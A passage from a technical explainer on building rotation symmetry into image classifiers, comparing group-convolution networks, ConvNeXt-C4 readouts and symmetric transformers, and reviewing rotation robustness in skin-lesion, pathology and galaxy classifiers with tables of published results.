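Turning φ therefore means turning each of its grids and applying that grid to the next map in order. Suppose a filter detects a corner from a vertical edge on the left and a horizontal edge at the top. Its copy turned 90 degrees anticlockwise responds to a horizontal edge at the bottom and a vertical edge on the left. Group convolution follows this rule exactly because all four copies use the same weights, whereas the curve detectors in InceptionV1 follow it only approximately, as a result of training.

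The extra maps increase the computation even when the number of weights stays the same. An ordinary layer with K input maps and K filters of 3 by 3 pixels has 9K² weights. In a group convolution, each filter needs four grids per incoming filter, so a layer with K/2 filters has the same number of weights, 4 × 9 × (K/2)². But this layer takes in 2K maps and produces 2K maps, so it needs about four times as many multiplications.

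Cohen and Welling used this halving to compare networks of equal size on rotated MNIST, a set of randomly turned digits. The ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%. A network with turned filters that kept only the largest of the four responses after every layer had an error rate of 3.21%, and one that did so only after the last convolution had 2.28%. This fits their argument that a network should keep track of each feature's angle until it has compared how the parts are arranged.

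Group convolution also helped on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are mostly upright. In a nine-layer network, using it for quarter-turns lowered the error from 9.44% to 8.84%, and adding mirror images lowered it to 7.59%. Cohen and Welling concluded that the method can work even when a dataset is not fully symmetric.

### How one pixel can break the symmetry

The guarantee can fail when pooling blocks don't cover the whole map, which engineers easily overlook. For example, a pooling step that takes the maximum of each two-by-two block in a five-by-five map ignores the last row and column. After a quarter-turn, the step ignores a different pair of the original map's edges, so the output changes by more than a reordering.

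*Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) gives the condition that prevents this. If the map is i values wide, each block is k wide and the blocks start s values apart, then i − k must be a multiple of s. In the example, 5 − 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2, but a map six values wide would work. Slightly changing the size of the input picture is often enough to satisfy the condition in every layer.

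They trained an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet with ordinary filters and with filters at four angles, and averaged its accuracy over all four positions of the test photographs:

| Network | Upright | Average over the four positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filters | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Four angles, condition violated | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Four angles, condition met | 72.6% | 72.6% |

The ordinary network's average includes its 70.0% accuracy on upright photographs, so it averaged only about 41% in the other three positions. The network with the flawed picture size lost over half of the protection its design was supposed to provide.

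Such a network can also learn to exploit the flaw. Edixhoven and colleagues measured how far the features departed from perfect equivariance and found that the departure in the last stage grew during training. This helped on the upright photographs of CIFAR-10, where the flawed network scored 94.8% and the exactly equivariant one 93.4%. But the departure also grew on patches of tissue, which have no right way up, so the network may have been learning accidental regularities in the collection.

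### ConvNeXt-C4 and its mixing formula

*Benefit of Structured Representations* brings group convolution to a modern design. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 whose accuracy rivals that of vision transformers. The new version, ConvNeXt-C4, has the same number of layers and the same number of feature maps, but divides the maps into four equal groups, one for each angle. (C4 is the mathematical name for the set of four quarter-turns.)

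Each block of layers separates two jobs that Cohen and Welling's formula does at once. It first slides a 7-by-7 filter over the maps, turned to match the angle of each group, without combining different maps. It then mixes the four groups at each position:

y[r] = Σ_s W[(s − r) mod 4] x[s].

Here x[s] is the list of features for angle s, y[r] is the new list for angle r, and "mod 4" means that the count starts again at 0 after 3. What matters is the difference between the two angles, so the formula needs only four sets of weights for the 16 pairs. Written out as a grid, with outputs as rows and inputs as columns, they are:

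```
W0  W1  W2  W3
W3  W0  W1  W2
W2  W3  W0  W1
W1  W2  W3  W0
```

For example, the four turned copies of the vertical-edge filter gave responses of 3, 0, −3 and 0 on the upright patch. With the made-up weights W0 = 2, W1 = 1 and W2 = W3 = 0, the outputs are 6, −3, −6 and 3. On the turned patch, the responses were 0, 3, 0 and −3, so the outputs are 3, 6, −3 and −6, which are the same four numbers shifted one place, with the last moved to the front.

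The remaining layers in each block process the four groups separately with the same weights. This sharing cuts the number of weights from 50.3 million to 8.4 million.

### A readout that keeps the angle and one that discards it

After the last block, the network averages each map over all positions. This leaves four lists, z₀ to z₃, each with 192 features. The researchers tested two ways to turn them into label scores.

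The equivariant readout joins the lists end to end and gives each its own weights:

scores = W₀z₀ + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + W₃z₃.

When the picture makes a quarter-turn, each list moves to the next place and is multiplied by different weights, so the label can change, as it did in the toy classifier for picket fences and window blinds. Only a readout with W₀ = W₁ = W₂ = W₃ guarantees that the label stays the same.

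The measurements show that a network can represent rotation almost perfectly and still give a rotated picture a different label nearly a third of the time. With the equivariant readout, 69% of ConvNeXt-C4's labels stayed the same under quarter-turns, barely more than the plain network's 66%. A plain network trained with quarter-turn augmentation kept 90%. Yet one linear rule explained 96% of how a quarter-turn changed ConvNeXt-C4's features, compared with only 28% for the plain network and 37% for the augmented one.

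The invariant readout replaces the four lists with their power spectrum, a set of quantities that don't change when the lists move round. For a feature with values a, b, c and d, these are

(a + b + c + d)², (a − c)² + (b − d)² and (a − b + c − d)².

These quantities are 81, 17 and 9 for the values 5, 2, 1 and 1. A quarter-turn changes the values to 1, 5, 2 and 1 but leaves the quantities the same, so the label can no longer depend on which of the four positions the picture is in.

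This readout probably discards more than the picture's angle. Its output has 768 numbers, four for each of the 192 features, which suggests that it treats each feature separately. Suppose two features both peak at 0 degrees in one picture, but in another, one peaks at 0 degrees and the other at 90. No rotation turns the first picture into the second, yet their power spectra can be identical. The readout may therefore have a milder form of the weakness in Cohen and Welling's network that pooled over angles too early.

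### Nine collections of upright pictures

The researchers trained each network from scratch on nine collections, each with 3,300 to 262,000 training pictures, and repeated every run three times. The table lists the collections from smallest to largest and gives accuracy on held-out pictures, averaged over the categories.

| Collection | Plain | Plain, with quarter-turn augmentation | C4, invariant readout | C4, equivariant readout |
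|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds (Oxford Pets) | 56.1% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| Aircraft models (FGVC-Aircraft) | 29.1% | 16.0% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| Household and office objects (Office-Home) | 54.7% | 39.9% | 58.4% | 65.8% |
| Mixed objects (Caltech-256) | 54.8% | 42.7% | 60.7% | 67.8% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 35.8% | 25.1% | 27.7% | 38.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 68.1% | 60.8% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
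| Materials (MINC-2500) | 64.1% | 63.1% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 69.4% | 68.9% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Tissue patches (PCam) | 83.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 67.5% |

The held-out pictures were evidently in their original positions, which mostly means upright for everything except the tissue patches. The researchers don't state outright that these pictures were left unrotated, but their training details mention rotation only for the augmented networks. The equivariant version's average gain of 10.3 points therefore comes from learning more from the same upright pictures, not from coping with turned ones. This is presumably because a filter that has learned an edge or a curve at one angle can detect it at the other three without further examples.

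Augmentation lowered the plain network's score by 7.7 points on average, but the test pictures were in positions that the network trained on even without augmentation. The table does not show the benefit of augmentation, which is steadier labels. Most of the loss was on the smaller collections, and scores on materials, dishes and tissue fell by about one point or less. Random tilts of up to 30 degrees lowered the plain network's score by only 2.0 points on average.

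Some of the gain may come from size instead of symmetry. The plain network has 50 million weights, which is large for a few thousand pictures, while ConvNeXt-C4 has a sixth as many weights. The researchers argue against this explanation because the two readouts differ by 5.0 points with the same number of weights. That difference shows that keeping the angle matters, but not that the plain network was a suitable size. When they switched to ConvNeXt Atto, a much smaller design, the gain fell from 11.8 points to 4.8. They take this to suggest that larger symmetric networks might gain even more, but it could equally mean that the large plain network was a weak baseline. Training a plain ConvNeXt with about 8 million weights the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

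### Why scenes may be different

The invariant version beat the plain network on eight collections but was 8 points less accurate on SUN397 (27.7% against 35.8%). The researchers don't explain why. The equivariant version gained 2.7 points on the same scenes, so the filters did not cause the loss, which must come from the readout.

A likely reason is that the layout of a scene helps identify it. Sky is normally at the top and floor at the bottom, and vertical lines can suggest a forest, while horizontal ones can suggest the seaside. In 2017, networks could identify the angle of SUN397 photographs with 95% to 98.5% accuracy, so the photographs contain plenty of information about orientation. An invariant readout discards that information, and a scene may have no single distinctive object to compensate.

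The gaps between the two readouts fit this account. The gap is 10.8 points for scenes, the largest of the nine, and less than 1 point for materials, dishes and tissue, where a close-up or a view from above often has no clear top.

The aircraft results are harder to explain. Aircraft pictures had the strongest preferred angle of the nine collections in the test that separates original pictures from turned ones, yet the invariant version beat the plain network on them by 19.5 points. The two measures that Lawrence and colleagues proposed may explain the difference between aircraft and scenes. Nearly every aircraft in the collection is level, so its angle is highly predictable but does little to identify the model. In scenes, the directions of lines and surfaces may differ from one category to the next. A researcher could test this by checking whether the invariant readout's extra errors on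 SUN397 occur mainly in categories with similar contents but different layouts.

### More pictures, less advantage

Across the nine collections, the gain of the equivariant version over the plain network shrinks as the number of training pictures N grows. The fitted line is

gain = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N.

| Training pictures | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.9 points |
| 100,000 | 4.1 points |
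| 267,000 | 0 |

Each tenfold increase in training pictures reduces the quarter-turn network's lead over the plain network by 9.7 points. The break-even point lies just beyond the largest of the nine collections, so it is a short extrapolation. ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training pictures, provides a rough check. The line predicts a 6.6-point lead for the plain network there. After training on ImageNet, the plain network led by 4.5 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs.

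The slope is uncertain because it depends heavily on the aircraft collection, which gained 27.9 points. Without aircraft, the loss per tenfold increase falls to 6.2 points. The researchers also repeated the experiment with two transformers, one with quarter-turn symmetry. The symmetric one did better on all nine collections, by 10.5 points on average but only 2.6 on aircraft. Its advantage shrank by 6.3 points per tenfold increase, but with nine collections that trend could be chance (p = 0.15).

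Pre-training on ImageNet reversed the result. When both networks were trained on ImageNet first and then briefly on each collection, the plain network was better on all nine, by 2.8 points on average. Pre-training had helped it most on the collections where symmetry had helped most when training from scratch. The researchers conclude that pre-training and symmetry are substitutes, since a network trained on over a million photographs has already processed edges and curves at every angle.

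Two details complicate this conclusion. ConvNeXt-C4 has far fewer weights in which to store what it learns from ImageNet, so its size may hold it back more than its symmetry does. The brief second stage of training also seems to have suited it badly on CIFAR-100, where it scored 75.7% from scratch, the highest of the four results, but only 62.5% after pre-training. The pre-trained plain network reached 70.0%.

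### What the readout uses

To test whether the equivariant readout relied on angle, the researchers replaced its four blocks of weights with their average, W̄. The scores then depend on the lists only through W̄(z₀ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃), which is the same for all four positions of a picture. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points in the networks trained from scratch and by 4.9 points in the pre-trained ones.

In the networks trained from scratch, only the original readout was right on 12.0% of the pictures, and only the averaged one was right on 2.8%. Accuracy dropped on every collection, so trained readouts do use the angle. But the researchers didn't retrain the readout after averaging its weights, and a readout that has learned to depend on four separate blocks will be less accurate without them, even if it could have learned to work without them. For networks trained from scratch, the 5.0-point gap between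 the two separately trained readouts is a fairer estimate of how much using the angle improves accuracy.

Across all nine collections, the gains from built-in rotation symmetry had no clear relation to scores on the original-or-turned test. Aircraft had the strongest preferred angle in that test and gained the most. Tissue patches, which might be expected to benefit most because they showed no preferred angle, gained 1.8 points.

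This makes sense if the benefit comes from small features, since an upright aircraft contains edges at many angles, just as a tissue sample does. But the evidence is weak, because the tissue collection is also the largest of the nine, and the plain network already scored 83% on it. Separating the effect of symmetry from that of dataset size would require training on subsets of the tissue patches as small as the aircraft collection.

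### Transformers with the symmetry built in

To follow quarter-turns, a vision transformer must meet one condition on its patch weights and another on its position codes. Ordinary training doesn't enforce either condition, but *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) builds both into the network. Its networks are also symmetric under mirroring, which makes eight transformations in all.

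The symmetry also saves arithmetic. In the simplest case, with mirroring alone, a feature has a left-facing value a and a right-facing value b, which mirroring swaps. An ordinary layer that turns two values into two new ones needs four multiplications. If the network stores the sum a + b and the difference a − b instead, mirroring leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference. A layer that respects the symmetry can't mix the two, so it needs only two multiplications. With eight transformations, the same method needs 12 multiplications instead of 64, or 5.33 times fewer.

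Nordström and colleagues made half of each network's layers symmetric. In the invariant version, the features then became invariant. In the hybrid version, ordinary layers followed, which were free to use the angle. These are the results on ImageNet for the larger of two sizes:

| Network | Weights | Upright accuracy | Change on randomly rotated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 632 million | 84.6% | −12.6 points |
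| Invariant | 362 million | 84.7% | 0.0 |
| Hybrid | 356 million | 85.0% | −13.4 points |

The hybrid had the highest accuracy on upright photographs, which the researchers attribute to the fact that it can use ImageNet's upright orientation. Full invariance lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points here and 0.5 in the smaller size.

These results also weaken the idea that symmetry stops helping beyond a few hundred thousand pictures. On all of ImageNet, the invariant transformer performed as well as the plain one. It kept more than half the weights, while ConvNeXt-C4 kept a sixth, which supports the suspicion that ConvNeXt-C4 lost ground after pre-training because it was small. Widening ConvNeXt-C4 until it had as many weights as the plain network would test this directly.

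Nordström and colleagues found a weakness on images where layout matters, such as those in SUN397. They also trained networks without labels and used the learned features to mark out regions in ADE20K's scenes. The invariant network scored 33.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct regions, below the plain network's 34.7 and the hybrid's 35.1.

*REViT* removes the position codes. It computes the inputs to each attention layer with small group convolutions, which carry information about relative positions. Attention then compares positions and angles together. On rotated digits, a plain transformer of similar size reached 81.3% accuracy without augmentation and 91.7% with it, while REViT with eight angles reached 98.0%. In a larger version, using more than eight angles made little difference, with 98.9% for eight, 99.0% for twelve and 98.9% for sixteen.

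On ImageNet, REViT scored 79.3%, compared with 72.1% for a plain transformer of similar size. This comparison favors REViT because the plain transformer was trained with rotation and mirroring augmentation, which can lower accuracy on upright photographs. The table doesn't include a plain transformer trained without this augmentation.

Attention over a whole picture takes a lot of computation because every position interacts with every other. *REViT-v2* (Zaheer, Moon and Park, 2026) restricts attention to square windows of 7 by 7 positions, which cuts the number of pairs on a 56 by 56 grid from 9.8 million to about 154,000. The network keeps its quarter-turn symmetry only if a turn moves whole windows onto whole windows, so the width of the grid has to be a multiple of seven. The largest version, with 47 million weights, reached 80.9% on ImageNet.

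### Arithmetic saved and time saved

Symmetric networks often need less arithmetic than plain ones, but the saving in time is usually smaller.

| Network | Arithmetic saved | Speed, plain network = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-C4, as first written | 1.6 times | 0.47 |
| ConvNeXt-C4, after optimisation | 1.6 times | 1.00 |
| Quick ViT, half the layers symmetric | 1.6 times | 1.15 |
| Quick ViT, all layers symmetric | 4.6 times | 1.47 |
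| Quick ViT, all layers, at the size of a 22-billion-weight model | 5.2 times | 3.54 |

The speeds are for labelling pictures, except in the last two rows, which come from timing tests of networks that had not been trained in that form.

This is because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large grids of numbers, which lets them do many calculations for each number they fetch from memory. A symmetric layer splits one large grid into several small ones, so the processor spends much of the time fetching and rearranging numbers while its arithmetic units sit idle. In a test of single layers, the 5.33-fold saving made a layer with 1,024 inputs 2.6 times as fast and one with 8,192 inputs 4.6 times as fast, so the approach suits very large models best.

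ConvNeXt-C4's speed depends heavily on how it is programmed. Its first version processed 1,089 pictures a second, against 2,321 for the plain network. Storing the rotated filters and merging the small grids into larger ones made it as fast as the plain network without changing the mathematics. Designs that add angles without saving arithmetic elsewhere can't match plain networks this way. The REViT paper acknowledges that its network is slower than plain networks with as many weights, and that its time and memory needs grow with the number of angles.

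### Does symmetry still pay at larger scales?

The best evidence on scale comes from three-dimensional data, where the symmetry is exact. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how solid objects fall and collide. Turning the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, turns the correct answer with it. They varied the amount of computation C over a factor of a thousand and fitted the lowest error each type of network could reach:

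plain: 1.03 / C^0.268, equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

C is the number of arithmetic operations, which ranges from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹. Over this range, the plain network's error is about twice the other network's. The plain network would eventually catch up if the slight difference between the exponents is real, but that difference is within the margin of error.

With few training scenes, a plain network could match the equivariant one if it trained on randomly rotated copies for thousands of passes. With unlimited scenes, these copies made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead. By contrast, ConvNeXt-C4's advantage vanished, perhaps because photographs lack the exact symmetry of falling objects and the angle of a photograph can be useful evidence. Brehmer and colleagues compared the plain and equivariant networks by the number of arithmetic operations, and they report that two networks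 with equal counts could differ up to tenfold in actual training time.

If the angle is useful, a network can receive it as a separate input. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a network that had to divide objects made of points in space into parts, such as the legs and seat of a chair. The separate input was a reference frame, a set of arrows that mark the object's standard orientation and turn with it.

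| Network | Objects in standard position | Randomly turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| Without rotation symmetry | 85.2 | 31.6 |
| With rotation symmetry | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| With rotation symmetry and a reference frame | 85.4 | 85.4 |

The scores measure overlap with the true parts, out of 100. Adding the frame made up for the drop in scores that the symmetry had caused on objects in standard position, and it preserved the network's tolerance of turned objects. Enlarging the networks without directional features until they took as long to train as the symmetric one hardly changed their scores. The symmetric network took about ten times as long per pass through the data as the basic versions.

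For photographs, the equivalent would be to give an equivariant network the upright direction, perhaps from the camera's orientation sensor. This might recover the accuracy that the invariant readout lost on scenes, but it would fail whenever the sensor was wrong.

### Why most models still lack it

Most widely used image models have no built-in rotation symmetry, and for their usual work the case for it is weak. Built-in symmetry helps a model learn from few examples, but these models train on huge collections, where that advantage shrinks or disappears. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that model size, the amount of data and the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the model's design does. Even in science, where symmetries are often exact, some prominent models no longer build them in. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins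 and other molecules, learns about rotation from augmented data instead.

Standard benchmarks also don't measure this benefit, because their photographs are upright. A network that loses 13 points on turned pictures can therefore rank above one that loses none. A developer who chooses by benchmark score would pick the hybrid transformer over the invariant one for a gain of 0.3 points.

Symmetric networks also have considerable practical drawbacks. Their layers need special programming to run fast, and an unsuitable picture size can break the guarantee. The exact guarantee covers only quarter-turns, while a carelessly held camera tilts a photograph by a few degrees. A team that wants the symmetry has to pre-train a new network, because the weights of existing models don't satisfy the sharing rules.

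Some of these reasons are becoming weaker. Quick ViTs match the accuracy of plain transformers on ImageNet with about 40% less arithmetic, and their speed advantage grows with model size. A developer could therefore adopt the symmetry to save computation and, by choosing the invariant version, also get stable labels under quarter-turns.

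## Skin lesions, tissue slides and galaxies, which have no right way up

Moles, tissue slices and galaxies have no top or bottom, so pictures of them can serve as a control case. If an orientation prior were the only reason that labels change with angle, classifiers trained on such pictures should give the same label at every angle. In several tests, rotating the pictures still changed the labels.

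Unlike the rabbit-duck drawing, a medical picture has the same correct label at every angle. A lesion is either cancerous or not, so if a classifier changes its answer when the photograph is rotated, at least one of its answers is wrong.

### Skin-lesion classifiers under stress

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The networks did at least as well as dermatologists on standard test pictures. Each network returns a probability of melanoma, and a lesion is flagged if that probability is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the network would flag the same share of melanomas that dermatologists would send for biopsy. For one collection of 101 lesions, the threshold was 20.9%.

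The researchers then rotated and mirrored the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. For 16 of the 101 lesions, at least one of these changes moved the probability across the threshold. The share of affected lesions ranged from 6.5% to 22% across the test collections. These figures combine all four kinds of change, so the share for rotation alone could be lower.

Most changes in probability were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points. A fall of that size takes a lesion across the threshold if it starts at 21.5%, but not if it starts at 80%. As with the rabbit-duck drawing, borderline cases change most easily, and these are the lesions for which a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion. In one published example, a simple alteration made the network miss a melanoma, which could delay treatment. An error in the other direction could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

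Young and colleagues were surprised by how much rotation, brightening and other changes affected the networks, because the networks had trained on copies altered in these ways. The test is an imperfect control, though, because the networks had first learned from ImageNet, and their filters may still have reflected its upright photographs.

Repeat photographs caused more disagreement than changes made in software. Of 79 lesions that a clinic had photographed more than once during the same visit, 24 (30%) received inconsistent decisions. These photographs differed in viewpoint and magnification as well as rotation.

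Commercial products have the same problem. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues tested a certified classifier on 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions. They photographed each lesion at quarter-turns and at two magnifications, and repeated some photographs without a deliberate change. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of cases. Agreement was similar across rotations and magnifications, and highest for plain repeats.

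The 7.5% is a rate per photograph, so it isn't comparable with the shares of lesions that Young and colleagues report. Each lesion has about seven photographs, so about six could be classified differently from the first. If these changes were independent, about 37% of lesions would change class at least once. The true share is probably lower, because changes tend to cluster on borderline lesions. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that doctors should use the classifier to support their decisions and not rely on it alone.

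Clinics have no standard orientation for photographing a lesion, as Hekler, Maron and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification*. At eight German hospitals, dermatologists took six photographs of each of 656 lesions, randomly varying the angle, the position and the type of light. The researchers compared three ways of using a ConvNeXt classifier: on one photograph, on one photograph plus altered copies, and on several real photographs, averaging the predictions in the last two cases.

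Accuracy improved about equally with both kinds of averaging. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mole. AUC rose from 0.905 with one photograph to 0.929 with altered copies and 0.930 with real photographs.

To measure consistency, Hekler and colleagues took the gap between the highest and lowest confidence across three photographs of the same lesion. Averaging over additional real photographs reduced the average gap from 0.149 to 0.115, but averaging over altered copies did not reduce it. This is probably because all copies of one photograph have the same reflections and hidden areas, so their errors do not cancel out.

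This result also suggests that angle was not the main source of disagreement between the real photographs, since averaging over rotated copies should otherwise have helped. The evidence is limited because the method used only a few copies and also changed their zoom and brightness. Other researchers can run similar tests on University Hospital Basel's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions*, a public collection of 585 photographs.

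### Tumours on tissue slides

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of stained tissue, where cells and glands lie at every angle. In *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018) found that the predictions of ordinary convolutional networks fluctuated erratically when they rotated or mirrored images of this tissue. They built a network with group convolution for quarter-turns and mirror images, and tested whether it could detect tumour in PCam, a collection of 327,680 small image patches of lymph node tissue.

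| Network | Weights | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 128,000 | 87.6% | 0.955 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 128,000 | 88.1% | 0.951 |
| Ordinary, larger, with augmentation | 902,000 | 87.2% | 0.946 |
| Quarter-turns built in | 125,000 | 89.0% | 0.945 |
| Quarter-turns and mirroring built in | 119,000 | 89.8% | 0.963 |

The last network scored best on both measures, by a margin similar to ConvNeXt-C4's small gain on the same collection. The evidence for rotation symmetry alone is weaker, because it raised accuracy by 1.4 points over the ordinary network but lowered AUC. AUC improved only when the researchers added mirroring.

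To check consistency, Veeling and colleagues rotated an image of a large region of tissue to 32 evenly spaced angles below 90 degrees and predicted where the tumour was at each angle. They then turned the prediction maps back to the same orientation and plotted how much the predictions varied at each point. The symmetric network's predictions varied less than the ordinary network's, except along the tumour's edge, even though its guarantee does not cover these intermediate angles. This was a visual comparison of one region, so it does not show how often labels change across a collection.

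It is still a better control than the skin tests. Lawrence and colleagues' original-or-turned test detected no preferred angle in PCam, which comes from the same slides as this region. An orientation prior is therefore unlikely to explain the ordinary network's fluctuations.

Later work extended the symmetry to more angles. Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues note in *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) that augmentation does not guarantee a stable output on tissue slides, and that an ordinary network may need to average its predictions over rotated copies of an image to perform at its best.

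*Dense Steerable Filter CNNs for Exploiting Rotational Symmetry in Histology Images* (2020) uses steerable filters, which avoid the damage that comes from rotating a small grid of weights by, say, 45 degrees. A steerable filter is a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, and changing the weights rotates it. For a smooth edge filter, two patterns are enough:

filter at angle θ = cos θ × vertical-edge filter + sin θ × horizontal-edge filter.

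According to *Seeing Straight at Any Rotation*, a summary of this work, the network with eight angles reached an AUC of 0.975 on tissue slides, compared with 0.968 for a network with ordinary group convolution and 0.949 for a leading network without rotation symmetry.

### Counting the arms of galaxies

In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers describe galaxies by answering questions such as "Is there any sign of a spiral arm pattern?" None of the answers depends on the angle of the picture. In 2013 and 2014, the project held a competition in which entrants received 61,578 labelled pictures and had to predict the share of volunteers who would choose each of 37 answers to 11 questions.

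*Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (Dieleman, Willett and Dambre, 2015) describes a convolutional network that exploits the rotational symmetry of galaxies and won a competition with 326 entries. For pictures on which the volunteers largely agreed, the network matched their consensus more than 99% of the time on most questions. This was an early success for the idea, but competition entries differ in many ways, so the win does not show how much the symmetry contributed. Agreement with the volunteers also does not measure whether the network's answers stay the same when a galaxy is rotated.

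### Steadier scores without better labels

*On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal*, from 2026, measures both accuracy and consistency. SE(2) is the set of all combinations of shifts and rotations in a plane. The paper's networks discard the angle of every small neighbourhood in every layer, but are designed to keep all other information.

At each position, the network measures how brightness varies around a circle. The k-th measurement uses a pattern that repeats k times per full turn, and its result is an arrow with a length and a direction. Rotating the neighbourhood by an angle θ leaves the arrow's length unchanged and turns its direction by k × θ. The lengths are therefore invariant already. To get more invariant features, the network takes the direction of arrow k and subtracts k times the direction of arrow 1:

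| | Before | After a turn of 15° |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of arrow 1 | 20° | 35° |
| Direction of arrow 2 | 70° | 100° |
| Arrow 2 minus twice arrow 1 | 30° | 30° |

The next layer receives the arrows' lengths and the cosines of these differences. When either arrow is very short, its direction is unreliable, so the network reduces the cosine's influence.

Cohen and Welling had warned that discarding angles early makes it hard to tell how parts are arranged. In this study, adding features that keep the angle did not improve accuracy on rotated digits. The researchers suggest that later layers can still infer the relative angles of parts from their positions.

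They measure inconsistency as the distance between the label scores for the original picture and those for a rotated version:

inconsistency = √[ Σ (score after rotation − score before)² ],

where the sum runs over all labels. Lower is better. The measure doesn't count changed labels. If the scores for two labels go from 5 and 2 to 4 and 2, the distance is 1 and the label stays the same. If they go from 2.1 and 2.0 to 2.0 and 2.1, the distance is only 0.14 but the label changes. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would also multiply the distance by ten without changing any label, so comparisons between networks are only approximate.

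The table compares these invariant networks with larger rotation-equivariant ones of the kind that Weiler and Cesa developed.

| Pictures | Accuracy, invariant | Accuracy, equivariant | Inconsistency, invariant | Inconsistency, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo, 8 categories | 83.3% | 84.4% | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Satellite scenes (RESISC45) | 85.8% | 84.0% | 1.66 | 5.13 |
| Satellite land use (EuroSAT) | 95.3% | 93.9% | 0.71 | 1.60 |
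| Bowel tissue | 92.3% | 91.6% | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| Microscope pictures of materials | 87.0% | 87.3% | 0.01 | 1.23 |

The invariant networks were more consistent on all five collections. They were also more accurate on the satellite pictures, but 1.1 points less accurate on the galaxies. Network size may partly explain the galaxy result, because the invariant network had 227,000 weights and the equivariant one had 363,000.

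### Too few pictures and too few pixels

Limited training data can create an orientation prior by accident. Suppose a collection includes only three melanomas with a certain dark streak, and each streak is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The chance that all three point the same way is one in 16, and if they do, a network could learn that direction as a sign of melanoma. With ten such melanomas, the chance falls to about one in 262,000.

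Augmentation breaks up such coincidences, but it covers only some of the possible angles. A network that trains on each picture 100 times, at a random whole-degree angle each time, will encounter about 87 of the 360 angles for that picture. Young and colleagues suggest this is why augmentation did not protect their classifiers. Neighbouring angles look similar, so a network doesn't need to train on every one, but its responses can still vary between the angles it trained on. Veeling and colleagues add that even a network that responds steadily when its training pictures are rotated may not do so with new ones.

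If limited data matters, built-in symmetry should help most when pictures are scarce. Veeling and colleagues tested this on Camelyon16, the collection of whole slides from which PCam comes, using a score out of 100 for locating tumours:

| Share of training slides | Ordinary, with augmentation | Symmetric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.7 | 84.0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 81.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 71.0 | 72.6 | 1.6 |
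| 12.5% | 55.4 | 60.7 | 5.3 |

The difference is largest with the fewest slides, but it does not grow steadily as the number of slides falls, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than any of the differences. On the microscope pictures, the invariant networks of 2026 also had their largest lead over an ordinary network trained with rotation augmentation at the smallest shares of the training data, and the lead narrowed as the data increased.

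Blurring from interpolation is another cause that doesn't depend on a preferred angle. The useful evidence may be fine detail at the edge of a lesion, so blurring could explain some of the changes that Young and colleagues found. It cannot explain the changes found in the certified classifier, because Zimmermann and colleagues took new photographs instead of rotating old ones with software.

The pixel grid also limits networks with built-in symmetry. The mathematics behind the 2026 networks assumes a continuous picture, so their invariance is only approximate on real pixels. Larger filters reduce the problem because they can represent a rotated pattern more faithfully. In a test without augmentation, larger filters considerably improved accuracy on digits turned by 45 degrees and hardly affected it on upright ones.

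### When a model is too small to be symmetric

More data and finer pixels would reduce these problems, but a model's limited size could still lead it to label rotated pictures differently. In *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, Chlon and Chlon (2026) prove that a model of limited size can sometimes do better by violating a symmetry that the task has, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

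Their simplest example compares two arrows of length 1 in three-dimensional space. The task is to compute the cosine of the angle between them, which stays the same if both arrows turn together. With coordinates x₁, x₂, x₃ for one arrow and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the other,

cosine = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃.

A model that can compute only two products does best to use x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, or a rotated version of it, and ignore the remaining axis. For two identical arrows along the first axis, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ correctly gives 1. If both arrows turn to point along the third axis, it gives 0, although the angle between them hasn't changed. A model with two products that treated all directions alike could only give the same answer for every pair of arrows.

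Rotation mixes the three products with one another, so they form a block, and a symmetric model has to use all three equally or none of them. More complicated comparisons have several blocks, and for directions in space the block sizes are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The following values come from one of the paper's examples, where "signal" is how much of the correct answer a component explains.

| Block | Components | Signal per component | Signal of the whole block |
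|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 3 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| Third | 5 | 0.36 | 1.80 |

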